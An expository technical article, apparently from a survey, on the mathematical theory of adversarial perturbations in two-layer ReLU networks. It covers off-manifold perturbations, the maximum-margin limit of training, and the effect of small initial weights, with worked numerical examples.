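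In a wide untrained network, the gradient changes little over a short move because few neurons switch between active and inactive. A neuron's input w_i · x has a standard deviation of 1 when x has length √d, and a move of length 1.4 in a fixed direction typically shifts it by 0.05 when d = 784. If the move is perpendicular to x and chosen independently of the weights, about 1.6% of the neurons switch. An attacker can use the weights to choose the move, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in the gradient for all moves up to a given length at once. They conclude that a single gradient step changes the label with high probability if d is large and the width is somewhat larger than d but not exponentially large.

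Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extend this to trained networks whose weights stay very close to their starting values. They bound the output, the length of the gradient and the change in the gradient along the step, and show that a step of length about ‖x‖/√d changes the label at any given input with high probability. Their result doesn't require data in a subspace, but each weight vector, of length about √d in their scaling, can move only a distance of order 1/√m. The width m must also be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times e^(d^0.24). If that constant were 1, no width would satisfy both conditions until d reached about 3 million, so the theorem mainly concerns very high dimensions. But in their experiments, perturbations of about this relative size also fooled trained two-layer networks.

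The first-order estimate seems to work well in deep networks of practical size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that higher-order effects could dominate for perturbations of a realistic size, but in their experiments the average gradient length closely predicted vulnerability.

None of this proves that a small orthogonal perturbation exists in the subspace setting. The orthogonal weights are still random there, but w_i · x_0, which determines how close neuron i is to switching, depends only on the part of the weights that training has changed. Training may have changed that part a lot and left many neurons close to switching at x_0, in which case the counting argument for untrained networks no longer applies.

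## Is there a small orthogonal perturbation that changes the label?

Melamed and colleagues prove that a small orthogonal perturbation that changes the label exists if the network is narrow compared with ℓ and the dimension is high. Neurons switch on and off as the input moves, but the proof uses a direction in which every switch helps the attacker.

Let x_0 be an input in P, and write b_i for w_i · x_0, the input that neuron i receives there. For any perturbation z in P⊥,

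N(x_0 + z) = Σ u_i ReLU(b_i + ŵ_i · z), summed over i = 1, …, m.

Training determines the numbers b_i, while the vectors ŵ_i keep their random starting values. As a function of z, the trained network is therefore a random two-layer network in ℓ dimensions, with bias terms that come from training. Since the theorem assumes nothing about the data within P, its proof can't assume much about the b_i.

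Changing the label requires some neurons that can pull the output towards the other label. In the three-neuron example above, no orthogonal perturbation changed the label of (1, 0). The only neuron with a negative output weight was inactive at that point and had no orthogonal weight, so no orthogonal perturbation could activate it and bring the output below zero. We call an active neuron "wrong-sign" if its output weight has the opposite sign to N(x_0), and write k′ for the number of wrong-sign neurons at x_0.

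### The perturbation

Suppose first that N(x_0) is positive. To build the perturbation, add up ŵ_i over all neurons with negative output weights, subtract ŵ_i for all neurons with positive output weights, and scale the result:

z = α(Σ ŵ_i over u_i < 0 − Σ ŵ_i over u_i > 0), with α = 8√m · d · |N(x_0)| / (ℓk′).

If N(x_0) is negative, the attacker uses −z instead. (The published formula for α contains N(x_0) rather than its absolute value. Read literally, it would reverse the sign twice for a negative output and make that output more negative.)

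A small example shows the idea. Let P consist of the first two of four coordinates, and suppose that the trained network has two neurons:

- Neuron 1 has weights (1, 0, 1, 0) and output weight +1/√2.
- Neuron 2 has weights (0, 1, 0, 1) and output weight −1/√2.

At (2, 1, 0, 0) the neurons receive inputs 2 and 1, so the network outputs 0.71. The direction ŵ_2 − ŵ_1 is (0, 0, −1, 1). Moving the input to (2, 1, −1, 1) changes the neurons' inputs to 1 and 2, and the output becomes −0.71. At (1, 2, 0, 0) the output is −0.71, and moving the opposite way, to (1, 2, 1, −1), changes it to 0.71.

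The orthogonal weights in this example are exactly perpendicular to each other, so the perturbation can raise one neuron's input and lower the other's without either change affecting the other. The same construction works in general because independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d), where log is the natural logarithm. Then, with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d) over the initialization, the perturbation changes the label and

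‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x_0)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ).

### The proof

When N(x_0) > 0, the perturbation z changes the input of neuron i by ŵ_i · z. Because z contains ŵ_i, this change includes the neuron's own term, which is α‖ŵ_i‖² if u_i is negative and −α‖ŵ_i‖² if u_i is positive. The rest is cross terms, which come from the dot products of ŵ_i with the other neurons' orthogonal weights.

Without the factor α, the own term is about ℓ/d. The cross terms sum to a random number of either sign, typically about √(ℓm)/d in size. The own term is larger by a factor of about √(ℓ/m), so if ℓ is large enough compared with m, the own term determines which way each neuron's input moves.

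Melamed and colleagues show that, with high probability, every ‖ŵ_i‖² is at least ℓ/(2d) and every neuron's cross terms sum to at most √(2ℓ(m − 1)log(m²d))/d in absolute value. Under the theorem's condition on ℓ, the bound on the cross terms is at most ℓ/(4d), half the lower bound on ‖ŵ_i‖². So the perturbation raises the input of every neuron with a negative output weight by at least αℓ/(4d), and it lowers the input of every neuron with a positive output weight.

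We can now follow the output:

- Neurons with positive output weights receive smaller inputs, so their contributions fall or stay at zero.
- Inactive neurons with negative output weights may switch on, which only lowers the output.
- Each of the k′ wrong-sign neurons stays active and lowers the output by at least αℓ/(4d√m).

The wrong-sign neurons together lower the output by at least k′αℓ/(4d√m), which is 2N(x_0) for the chosen α. The new output is therefore at most −N(x_0).

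### Why not follow the gradient?

The steepest orthogonal direction is the gradient's projection g, the sum of u_i ŵ_i over the active neurons only. A step against g has no terms from the inactive neurons, so their inputs change only through cross terms with the active ones. These are as likely to be positive as negative, so inactive neurons with positive output weights might switch on and push the output back up. Melamed and colleagues avoid this by including every neuron in the sum.

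The output initially changes more slowly along the theorem's direction than along the gradient. In the example with d = 784, ℓ = 752 and half of the neurons active, the initial slopes are about 0.49 and 0.69, respectively. To first order, cancelling an output of 1 therefore takes a move of 2.0 along the theorem's direction, compared with 1.4 along the gradient.

In return, the direction no longer depends on x_0. An attacker who knows the orthogonal weights can compute it once and use it for every input in P, adjusting only the length and the sign. The proof still holds when α is larger than necessary, so a single perturbation can change the label of every positively classified input in a finite collection, as long as each input has at least one wrong-sign neuron. Bubeck and colleagues had already pointed out that the same kind of sum gives a universal direction in untrained ReLU networks.

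The random events in the proof are also the same for every input x_0, because they involve only the lengths of the ŵ_i and their dot products. If these events occur, the theorem's conclusion holds for every input in P with k′ ≥ 1 and a non-zero output. The lower bound on the steepness, by contrast, has a separate probability of failure for each input.

### How narrow must the network be?

For MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions (d = 784, ℓ = 752), the theorem covers networks with at most three hidden neurons, because it requires ℓ to be at least 567 for three neurons and at least 906 for four. Even for these small networks, the formula for α divides by zero when there is no wrong-sign neuron. Before training, this is the case for about two thirds of three-neuron networks with a positive output. The probability bound also includes the term 5/√d, which is 0.18 here, so the guaranteed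 probability is at most 82%.

The limit on the network's width rises slowly with the dimension. It would be eight neurons for CIFAR-10 images in a 100-dimensional subspace. If 96% of the dimensions are still orthogonal to the data, a width of 100 neurons requires about 67,000 input dimensions, and the limit for photographs with 224 × 224 pixels is about 200 neurons.

Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof. Much of the limitation comes from requiring every neuron to move in the right direction. The table compares the own term with the typical cross terms at d = 784 and ℓ = 752, again without the factor α.

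| Width m | Own term | Typical cross terms | Neurons whose input moves the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.05 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 3.5 | 39% |

The theorem no longer applies at width 100, but the proof's description of the neurons is still nearly right. At width 1,000, that description is wrong for about a fifth of them.

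But the label depends only on the sum of the neurons' contributions. If the set of active neurons stayed fixed, the cross terms would mostly cancel in that sum, and their remainder would be less than a tenth of the own terms' total at any width. The difficulty in a wide network is that some neurons switch on or off, and the cross terms determine which ones.

### How long is the perturbation?

If half of the neurons are active and half of those are wrong-sign, m/k′ is 4. For d = 784 and ℓ = 752, the theorem's bound on the perturbation's length is then 46 times the output. An input with coordinates of size 1 has length 28, so even for an output of 1, the bound exceeds the length of the input. Replacing the whole image with zeros is therefore a smaller perturbation than the bound allows, and it brings the output to zero.

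This doesn't mean that attackers need such long perturbations. We can trace the gap between 46 and the first-order estimate of 2.0 to individual steps of the proof:

| Step | Factor | Length for an output of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate along the universal direction | | 2.0 |
| Counting only the wrong-sign neurons | 2 | 4.1 |
| Bringing the output to −1 rather than 0 | 2 | 8.2 |
| Allowing each ‖ŵ_i‖² to be half its typical size | 2 | 16 |
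| Allowing the cross terms to cancel half of what remains | 2 | 33 |
| Bounding the length of z from above | √2 | 46 |

Most of these factors allow for events that are very unlikely or don't matter much. The first-order estimate has the opposite weakness, since it ignores switching.

The theorem's bound is more informative in very high dimensions. If ℓ/d and k′/m stay above fixed positive values as d grows, the bound is a constant times the output, while the length of the input grows like √d. For an output of 1, the bound drops below the length of the input at about 2,100 dimensions. For a photograph with 224 × 224 pixels, the bound is 12% of the input's length if the output is 1 and 60% if the output is 5.

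Training can weaken the bound by reducing k′. When the network trains on x_0 itself, its contribution to each gradient step lowers the inputs of the wrong-sign neurons at x_0, and some may switch off. In the two-step calculation by hand, neither training point had a wrong-sign neuron, so the theorem would give no useful bound at those points.

An experiment on trained networks gives a better idea of practical distances. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, trained networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with every image scaled to length 28. When they attacked 1,000 images with gradient descent, a perturbation a few units long was enough to change the label of most of them. This is much closer to the first-order estimate than to 46, but the attacks could use any direction, and the images had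 not been projected onto a subspace. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far an attacker restricted to orthogonal directions would have to go.

### Random networks of any width

For networks with purely random weights, a series of papers has removed almost all restrictions on width. In most of these results, the perturbation has length of order ‖x‖/√d, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor.

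The theorem of Daniely and Schacham covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. In a two-layer network, this means m is much smaller than d. The weight vectors are then nearly perpendicular, so the neurons' contributions to the gradient can't cancel out as long as a fixed share of the neurons is active. The gradient stays large along the attacker's whole gradient descent path, so the output reaches zero after a short distance. The width condition resembles the one in the subspace theorem, and Daniely and Schacham conjectured that their result holds without it.

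Bubeck and colleagues' single-step result confirmed this for two-layer ReLU networks, but did not cover widths close to the dimension d or exponentially large widths. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) covers both cases with a theorem that only requires the width and the dimension to go to infinity, at any relative rate.

Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear in every direction around x. Montanari and Wu show this only along the gradient, which is all an attacker needs. As in the proof of the steepness bound, once we fix a few projections of the weight matrix, such as the neurons' inputs at x, the rest of the matrix is still Gaussian and independent of them, so we can calculate how the output changes after a step along the gradient.

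Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the two-layer result to any fixed number of layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), provided no layer is exponentially wider than another. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose number of layers grows like a suitable power of d computes an almost constant function and so has no adversarial examples.

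The newest results concern convolutional networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers ReLU networks of fixed depth with no upper limit on width. The proof relies on the fact that rotating the input doesn't change the distribution of a random network's outputs. Typically, each label is assigned to a sizeable share of the rotated versions of an input, and in high dimension almost every point lies close to any set that large. The argument proves that an adversarial example exists but doesn't show how to find it. Daniely and Mehalel show that a single gradient step finds one, but their result requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and layers that don't widen too much.

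### Can the width condition go for trained networks?

These results suggest that width alone does not protect a network. An untrained network is vulnerable whether it has fewer neurons than input dimensions or vastly more. In the subspace setting, the trained network's weight components orthogonal to the subspace are just as random, so it would be surprising if the network became safe as soon as m exceeded ℓ.

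However, training determines the b_i, so neurons with positive output weights may end up closer to switching than neurons with negative ones. This imbalance can have a large effect in a very wide network.

Suppose, for example, that N(x_0) is positive and half of the neurons are wrong-sign, meaning that they have negative output weights, and are well inside their active range. Nearly all of the others are exactly at the threshold, b_i = 0, and a few strongly active ones keep the output positive. Any orthogonal perturbation z switches on about half of the neurons at the threshold, which raises the output by about 0.2‖z‖√(m/d). The wrong-sign neurons can lower it by at most about 0.7‖z‖. If m = 400d, the rise is about 4‖z‖ in every direction, well above the largest possible drop, so no small orthogonal perturbation changes the label even though half of the neurons are wrong-sign.

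Frozen Gaussian weights alone don't make every very wide network vulnerable. A proof without the width condition must use some information about the b_i. Ordinary training probably doesn't produce a network like this example, because training on x_0 tends to push the wrong-sign neurons down towards the threshold and the others up, away from it. Neurons that switch on after a perturbation would then mostly help the attacker. But the other training inputs also move the b_i, and a theorem that allows any data in P can't rule out unfavourable cases.

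Daniely's rotation argument has a different problem. With the training data fixed, the only rotations guaranteed to preserve the trained network's distribution are those that fix every point of P. These rotations don't move x_0, so there are no rotated versions of it to compare.

Wang and colleagues get around the problem by keeping the weights close to their initial values during training. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) changes the activation function instead. It keeps the subspace setting and ordinary gradient descent but replaces ReLU with a smooth function whose slope never falls below a positive constant. An example is a smoothed leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number rather than replacing them with zero. Neurons then never switch off completely, and their slopes change gradually.

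Their result applies when m is at least of order ℓ, the range the ReLU theorem excludes. If ℓ is also a fixed fraction of d, the orthogonal part of the gradient changes by only a vanishing fraction over any orthogonal perturbation much shorter than √ℓ. Together with the inequality of Bubeck and colleagues, this implies that a step along the orthogonal gradient changes the label if the output is small enough for that step to be much shorter than √ℓ.

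The proof treats the neurons' contributions to the change in the gradient as independent with mean zero. They are before training, but training can make the sign of u_i depend on b_i, and the contributions may then share a drift. For a perturbation of length R, the drift is at most of order R√m/d, so it is negligible when m is much smaller than (d/R)². The argument doesn't cover wider networks without further work.

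The constants are again too large for the bound to be informative at practical sizes. The bound on the change in the gradient is 3.6 for ℓ = 752, a width of 1,000, a perturbation of length 1.4, a 1% chance of failure and an activation whose slope changes at a rate of at most 1. But the gradient's orthogonal part has a length of at most about 1 if the activation's slope never exceeds 1.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir also explain why they can't include ReLU. The number of neurons that switch depends on the trained weights, and without a positive minimum slope the gradient could be close to zero. They suggest that assuming random Gaussian data or using far more neurons than training points could solve this, but either would make the theorem less general than the original.

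## Does the vulnerability disappear with longer training?

The bound on the orthogonal steepness holds however long training runs. But the outputs on the training data keep growing, so at the same steepness an attacker needs a larger perturbation to cancel them. Haldar and colleagues therefore argue that the orthogonal weights stop mattering in the limit of infinite training. They attribute the result of Melamed and colleagues to finite training and large initial weights. They accept that this effect may play some role in practice, because training is always finite, but they don't think it is the main cause of off-manifold adversarial examples.

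### The maximum-margin limit

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proved the theorem behind this objection. It applies to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the trained weights by a positive number S multiplies the output by S^L for some fixed order L. The two-layer network without biases has L = 1 if only the first layer trains and L = 2 if both do.

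Suppose that the loss falls far enough to guarantee a correct label on every training input. From then on, the weights grow without limit while their direction settles down. (For ReLU networks, the proof is for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that the direction converges to a single limit.) The limit is a candidate solution, up to scale, of the maximum-margin problem:

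minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_j · N(x_j) ≥ 1 for every training input x_j,

where θ is the vector of trained weights. In other words, we look for the shortest weights that achieve a margin of 1.

"Candidate solution" means that the weights satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any solution must satisfy but which don't guarantee one. At a solution, shortening the weights any further would violate some constraint, so the pull towards shorter weights exactly balances the push from the constraints. For the first-layer weights, this gives

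w_i = Σ c_j y_j u_i a_ij x_j, summed over the training inputs.

As before, a_ij is 1 if neuron i is active at x_j and 0 if not, except that it can take any value from 0 to 1 if x_j is exactly at the neuron's threshold. Each c_j is non-negative, and is zero unless y_j · N(x_j) = 1, so only inputs on the margin contribute.

This looks like the formula for a gradient step, but without a starting value. Each w_i is a sum of multiples of training inputs, so it lies in P and its orthogonal part ŵ_i is zero. The limiting network's output therefore doesn't depend on the orthogonal part of its input, so no orthogonal perturbation, however large, can change its label.

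In the two-point example we trained by hand, the KKT conditions give c_1 = c_2 = 1, w_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and w_2 = −w_1. This is network A, introduced at the beginning, which has no orthogonal weights.

The orthogonal weights never change during training, but the rest of the weight vector grows, so their share of it shrinks towards zero. This is consistent with Haldar and colleagues' statement that the orthogonal weights converge to zero, because the convergence theorem is about the direction of the weight vector.

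### How fast does the boundary move away?

In the two-point example, each step increases the output q at (1, 1) by 1/(1 + e^q), which is close to e^(−q) once q is large, so q is approximately log t after t steps.

| Steps | Output at (1, 1) | Length of ŵ_1 | Orthogonal distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.99 | 13.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.99 | 19.7 |

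The length of w_1's component along the line happens to equal the output, so the ratio of ŵ_1's length to that component's length falls from nearly 1 to 1/14.

Neither side of the dispute works out a general rate for the distance, but we can derive one. Suppose the direction of the trained weights has settled, and further training multiplies the part of every w_i in P by S while leaving ŵ_i alone. Write b_i for the input that neuron i received at x_0 before this further training. At x_0 + z, the neuron now receives

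S b_i + ŵ_i · z = S (b_i + ŵ_i · (z/S)).

Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the output at x_0 + z is S times the earlier network's output at x_0 + z/S. An orthogonal perturbation that changed the label before must therefore be exactly S times as long to change it now. This holds without the first-order estimate, however many neurons the perturbation switches on or off.

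If the output layer trains as well, its weights also grow by the factor S. That rescales the output but doesn't move the boundary, so the distance still grows by the same factor.

Lyu and Li prove that the length of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/L). The orthogonal distance to the boundary therefore grows like log t when the output layer is fixed, and like √(log t) when both layers train. It grows more slowly in the second case because the larger output weights also make the network steeper in the orthogonal directions.

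Both rates are very slow. Doubling the distance requires squaring the training time if the output layer is fixed, and raising it to the fourth power if both layers train. Starting from 10,000 steps, that means training to 10^8 steps in the first case and 10^16 in the second.

### Does training ever get that far?

Melamed and colleagues address this in a remark on the size of the margin. The slope of the logistic loss decays exponentially as the margin grows, and is only about d^(−log d) at a margin of log²(d). This is smaller than one over any polynomial in d, so polynomially many further steps make almost no difference. (The published derivative has an extra factor of q, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Training therefore effectively stops while the outputs on the margin are at most of order log²(d), far below the input's length of √d when d is large.

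The bound on the perturbation's length drops below the input's length only when d reaches roughly 20,000. For d = 784, log²(d) is 44, and cancelling an output of 44 at a steepness of 0.69 would take a perturbation of length 64, more than twice the length of the input. But log²(d) is a loose upper limit on the output because it has to cover every polynomial training time, and log t is a better guide to the outputs that training actually reaches.

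The next table uses log t as the output and a steepness of 0.7, as in the earlier worked example. Only the first layer trains. Larger steps or longer inputs would multiply the effective training time by a constant and so add a fixed amount to the output.

| Steps | Output | First-order distance | Share of input length, d = 784 | Share of input length, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 35% | 2.5% |
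| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 20 | 70% | 5.1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 30 | 106% | 7.6% |

Whether longer training removes the vulnerability depends on the dimension d. For inputs the size of an MNIST image, a long but feasible training run can push the boundary far away in the orthogonal directions. For a photograph with 224 × 224 pixels, the distance to the boundary in these directions is still less than a tenth of the input's length after a billion steps, and would match the input's length only after about e^270 steps. In general, the training time needed grows exponentially with √d.

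Ordinary training also stops early. Haldar and colleagues trained networks to tell photos of dogs from photos of churches and ended with a loss of about 0.02. If every image has the same loss, that corresponds to an output of only 3.9.

Increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks, however, avoids the slow growth. Lyu and Li did this with convolutional networks on MNIST. With a constant step size, the normalized margin (the margin divided by ‖θ‖^L) was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the training set. With a step size that rose as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, and the loss dropped below 10^(−800). They also found that longer training noticeably improved robustness on both training and test images. A loss of 10^(−800) corresponds to an output of about 1,800. If the two-layer networks in the table reached outputs that large, they would no longer be vulnerable to orthogonal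 perturbations, even for photographs. So the reply in the remark holds for the step sizes people normally use, but not for every way of running gradient descent.

### Adversarial examples that survive the limit

A network at the maximum-margin limit is perfectly robust to perturbations orthogonal to its data, but it can still be vulnerable to perturbations in other directions. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this vulnerability for training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

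Take 784 training inputs in 784 dimensions, where x_i has 28 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Half of them have the label +1 and half −1. Consider two networks with biases, each with one neuron per input and output weights u_i = y_i:

- The first has w_i = 2x_i/784 and bias −1.
- The second has w_i = x_i/784 and bias 0.

Both networks output exactly y_i at x_i. The second has smaller weights and biases, so it does better in the maximum-margin problem. But in the first network, the bias of −1 means that each input must move a distance of 14 to switch on any other neuron, and no perturbation shorter than 14 changes a label. In the second network, every input is exactly at the threshold of all the other neurons.

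Adding 4/784 times the sum of all the negative inputs to a positive input perturbs it by a length of 2.8. In the second network, this perturbation switches on all 392 neurons with negative output weights. Each contributes −4/784, for a total of −2, so the output falls from 1 to −1. The shorter weights make this network about five times easier to fool than the first.

By the general theorem, every network satisfying the KKT conditions has this kind of weakness. If there are r training inputs and each class has at least a fixed share of them, a perturbation of length of order √(d/r) along Σ y_j x_j, added for one class and subtracted for the other, changes the network's label for every training input. The theorem requires r to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute dot product between two different training inputs. For random inputs, r can be as large as about √d/log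 d, and the perturbation's length is then roughly d^(1/4). Networks that need perturbations of order √d also exist, but gradient flow doesn't converge to them.

This result does not depend on the initial weights or the width. When Vardi and colleagues varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons in experiments, the length of the perturbation barely changed. The perturbation also worked on datasets far larger than the theorem covers. It changed the labels of all inputs whose outputs were within 10% of the margin, which included at least 92% of the inputs in the larger datasets.

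To get close to the limit, they had to increase the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps until the loss was below 10^(−30). The practical objection to an infinite-time argument therefore applies to their theorem too, although the experiments suggest that the theorem's prediction holds at that loss.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to clustered data and to inputs outside the training set. The data form K clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and Gaussian noise in every direction around each centre. Given somewhat more than K training inputs, a network at the limit labels nearly all new inputs correctly. Yet the network's label for nearly all of them changes under a perturbation with length of order √(d/K) along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. Again, a much more robust network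 exists, for which changing the label takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

Their explanation uses a linear classifier whose weight vector is that same signed sum of centres, divided by d. Its output on a typical input is of order 1, but its gradient has length about √(K/d) because it responds to all K centres at once. A robust network would respond only to the centre nearest the input. Frei and colleagues prove that ReLU networks at the limit are still sensitive to all K directions, even though they aren't linear.

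When there are many clusters, these label changes are real errors. The cluster centres are about √(2d) apart, so a perturbation much shorter than that leaves the input closest to its own cluster. If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier would still label it correctly.

The perturbations are sums of training inputs or cluster centres. They work because the network has learned large weights along these directions, not because of leftover random weights, so longer training doesn't remove the vulnerability.

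### Clusters with random offsets

Haldar and colleagues adapt the proof of Frei and colleagues to get an off-manifold result that doesn't depend on the initial weights. They start with K clusters centred in a subspace P of dimension d − ℓ. They shift all inputs in a cluster by the same random offset, a Gaussian vector with standard deviation τ in each of the d coordinates, and add a small amount of noise, of length at most 1, to each input. Each cluster therefore lies close to its own shifted copy of P.

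A direction is off-manifold if it is perpendicular to the original subspace P. The shifted data don't lie in P, so an off-manifold direction is not necessarily perpendicular to the data. Without the noise, the offsets add at most K new directions to the span of the training data. The KKT conditions no longer force the weights' components in these directions to be zero. The off-manifold part of each weight vector is now a weighted sum of the offsets' off-manifold parts (plus noise).

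The perturbation in their theorem points along the sum of those parts, each multiplied by its cluster's label. If the inputs within the clusters vary in every direction of P, this sum lies in the span of the noise-free training data. It therefore differs from the direction in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, which is perpendicular to every training input. The offsets differ between clusters, so they carry information about the label, and the network learns to use it. The Pythagorean argument doesn't apply here either, because a perturbation along the offsets can bring an input closer to clusters of the other class.

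When each class has at least a fixed share of the clusters, the theorem guarantees a label-changing perturbation in this direction whose Euclidean (L2) length is at most of order

(d − ℓ)/(τ√(Kℓ)),

and whose largest change to any single coordinate (the L∞ size) is at most of order

(d − ℓ)√(log(2ℓ))/(ℓτ).

Both bounds fall as ℓ grows, so Haldar and colleagues conclude that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and the dimension of the input makes a network more vulnerable. However, for a fixed τ, the offsets also get longer as ℓ grows. The L2 bound is (d − ℓ)/(h√K), where h = τ√ℓ is the typical length of an offset's off-manifold part. Adding orthogonal dimensions therefore doesn't change this bound if h and the dimension of P (d − ℓ) stay fixed.

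The L∞ bound still falls, roughly as 1/√ℓ, because the same perturbation spreads over more coordinates. But if P is tilted so that the inputs' length also spreads evenly over the coordinates, the inputs' coordinates shrink just as fast.

### How large are the offsets and the perturbation?

The assumptions also restrict h quite severely. One of them, which Haldar and colleagues call mild, requires

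h > 2(10K + 1)√(13/8),

or about 25.5K. With two clusters, the offsets must be longer than about 54, and with ten clusters, longer than about 257. These numbers are small compared with the length of the cluster centres, √(d − ℓ), only if the dimension of P is large.

The shifts do have to be small, because another assumption requires different clusters to be nearly perpendicular even after the shifts. From its constants, we calculate that h must be less than about √(d − ℓ)/(61K). For two clusters, both assumptions can hold only if the subspace P has at least about 79 million dimensions. Haldar and colleagues estimate that MNIST and CIFAR-10 images have between 9 and 38 intrinsic dimensions, depending on the dataset and the method.

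The upper limit on h also makes the L2 bound large compared with the input's length. Dividing (d − ℓ)/(h√K) by that length, about √(d − ℓ), gives √(d − ℓ)/(h√K), which is more than 61√K. For two clusters, the bound is at least 86 times the input's length even with the leading constant set to 1. The ratio grows with the number of clusters, and the constants in the proof increase it further.

The theorem shows that moving far enough along the offsets changes the label, but not that a small move is enough. Better constants would probably lower the required dimension, but under these assumptions the ratio would still grow with the number of clusters.

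### What happens in simulation

Haldar and colleagues' simulations are more informative than the bound. They generated 1,000 inputs from clusters in a 100-dimensional subspace, with offsets of length about 1 or 10, and varied the input dimension. They trained both layers of a network with 2,000 hidden neurons for 1,000 steps of gradient descent, using standard initialization. Then they measured the perturbation length needed to reduce accuracy to 10%, with attacks restricted to P, restricted to the directions perpendicular to P, or unrestricted.

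As the input dimension grew, shorter off-manifold perturbations were enough to change the prediction, and unrestricted attacks also moved inputs increasingly off the manifold. These perturbations are much too short for the theorem to apply, so the vulnerability doesn't seem to require its extreme assumptions.

An off-manifold attack in this simulation can exploit both the weights learned along the offsets and the frozen random weights in all other directions. To separate the two, Haldar and colleagues repeated the simulation with initial weights a hundredth of the usual size, and again with a weight decay of 0.1. Either change should almost eliminate the frozen weights. Weight decay shrinks them by a factor of about 150 over 500 steps of size 0.1. Robustness improved only slightly, and the networks remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks as before.

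This is good evidence that frozen weights weren't the main problem for these datasets. But all of the datasets had offsets, which gave the networks something to learn outside P. If the data lay exactly in P, the frozen weights would be the only source of orthogonal sensitivity.

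## How far do small initial weights and weight decay help?

When the data lie exactly in P, shrinking the frozen weights must help against orthogonal perturbations. Melamed and colleagues analyse small initial weights and weight decay as ways to do this. Both methods also change the weights inside P, which causes most of their drawbacks.

### Starting from smaller weights

The upper bound derived earlier limits the orthogonal part g of the input gradient to a length of β√(2kℓ/m) with high probability, where β is the standard deviation of each initial weight. No more than m neurons can be active and no more than d directions can be orthogonal to the data, so this bound is never above β√(2d). Choosing β = 1/(d√2) gives

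‖g‖ ≤ √(2d)/(d√2) = 1/√d.

By the first-order estimate, an input with an output of 1 must then move at least √d before the output reaches zero. If its coordinates are of size 1, this distance equals the input's norm.

Standard initialization has β = 1/√d, so the weights must start √(2d) times smaller than usual, a factor of 40 for MNIST images and about 550 for photographs with 224 × 224 pixels. The bound is slightly conservative. In the earlier example with d = 784, ℓ = 752 and half of the neurons active, the smaller weights reduce the typical steepness from 0.69 to 0.017 and raise the estimated distance for an output of 1 from 1.4 to 57, twice the length of the input.

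In the setting of the theorems, small initial weights barely slow training. The gradient for w_i is a sum of training inputs with coefficients s_j a_ij y_j u_i. The size of the initial weights affects only s_j, which is close to 0.5 when the outputs are close to zero, so the first steps are as large as usual however small β is.

### What very small weights cost

This changes when all layers start small and all of them train. Each layer's gradient contains the product of the other layers' weights, so when all the weights are small, the gradients are small too. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) gives a lower bound on the time gradient flow needs to leave the neighborhood of the origin. For two layers, this bound grows like log(1/S), where S is the size of the initial weights. For L > 2 layers, it grows like 1/S^(L−2). Making the initial weights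 40 times smaller therefore adds a fixed amount to the bound for a two-layer network, but multiplies it by about 64,000 for a five-layer network.

He, Tsai and Ward prove a bound with the same exponent for deep linear networks. In their simulation, a six-layer linear network whose layers initially multiplied out to a weight vector of length 1/64 stayed near the origin for a while before learning quickly. They say the delay is generally hard to notice with SGD and an ordinary random initialization.

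This delay is easy to avoid. Only the first layer has weight components orthogonal to the data, so the later layers can start at their usual size, which keeps the first layer's gradient at its usual size too.

Small initial weights have a second drawback, which affects even two-layer networks. While the outputs are close to zero, every s_j is about 0.5, so neuron i moves along u_i Σ a_ij y_j x_j, a direction that depends only on the sign of u_i and on which inputs activate the neuron. If the starting weights are tiny, this movement soon outweighs them, and neurons that share both end up pointing the same way. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) calls this early alignment and notes that extending it to networks with more than two layers is still an open problem.

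Early alignment makes the network simpler, which can be useful, but it can also leave too few distinct neurons to fit the data. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) gives a regression example with three training points. Even with infinitely many neurons, gradient flow from small weights converges to the best linear fit, although a better fit exists.

The network cannot learn properly at β = 0. Most software treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero, so the first-layer gradient is zero and the first-layer weights never change. If the slope is set to one instead, all neurons with the same output weight receive identical updates throughout training, and a network of any width behaves like one with two neurons.

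### Shrinking the weights during training

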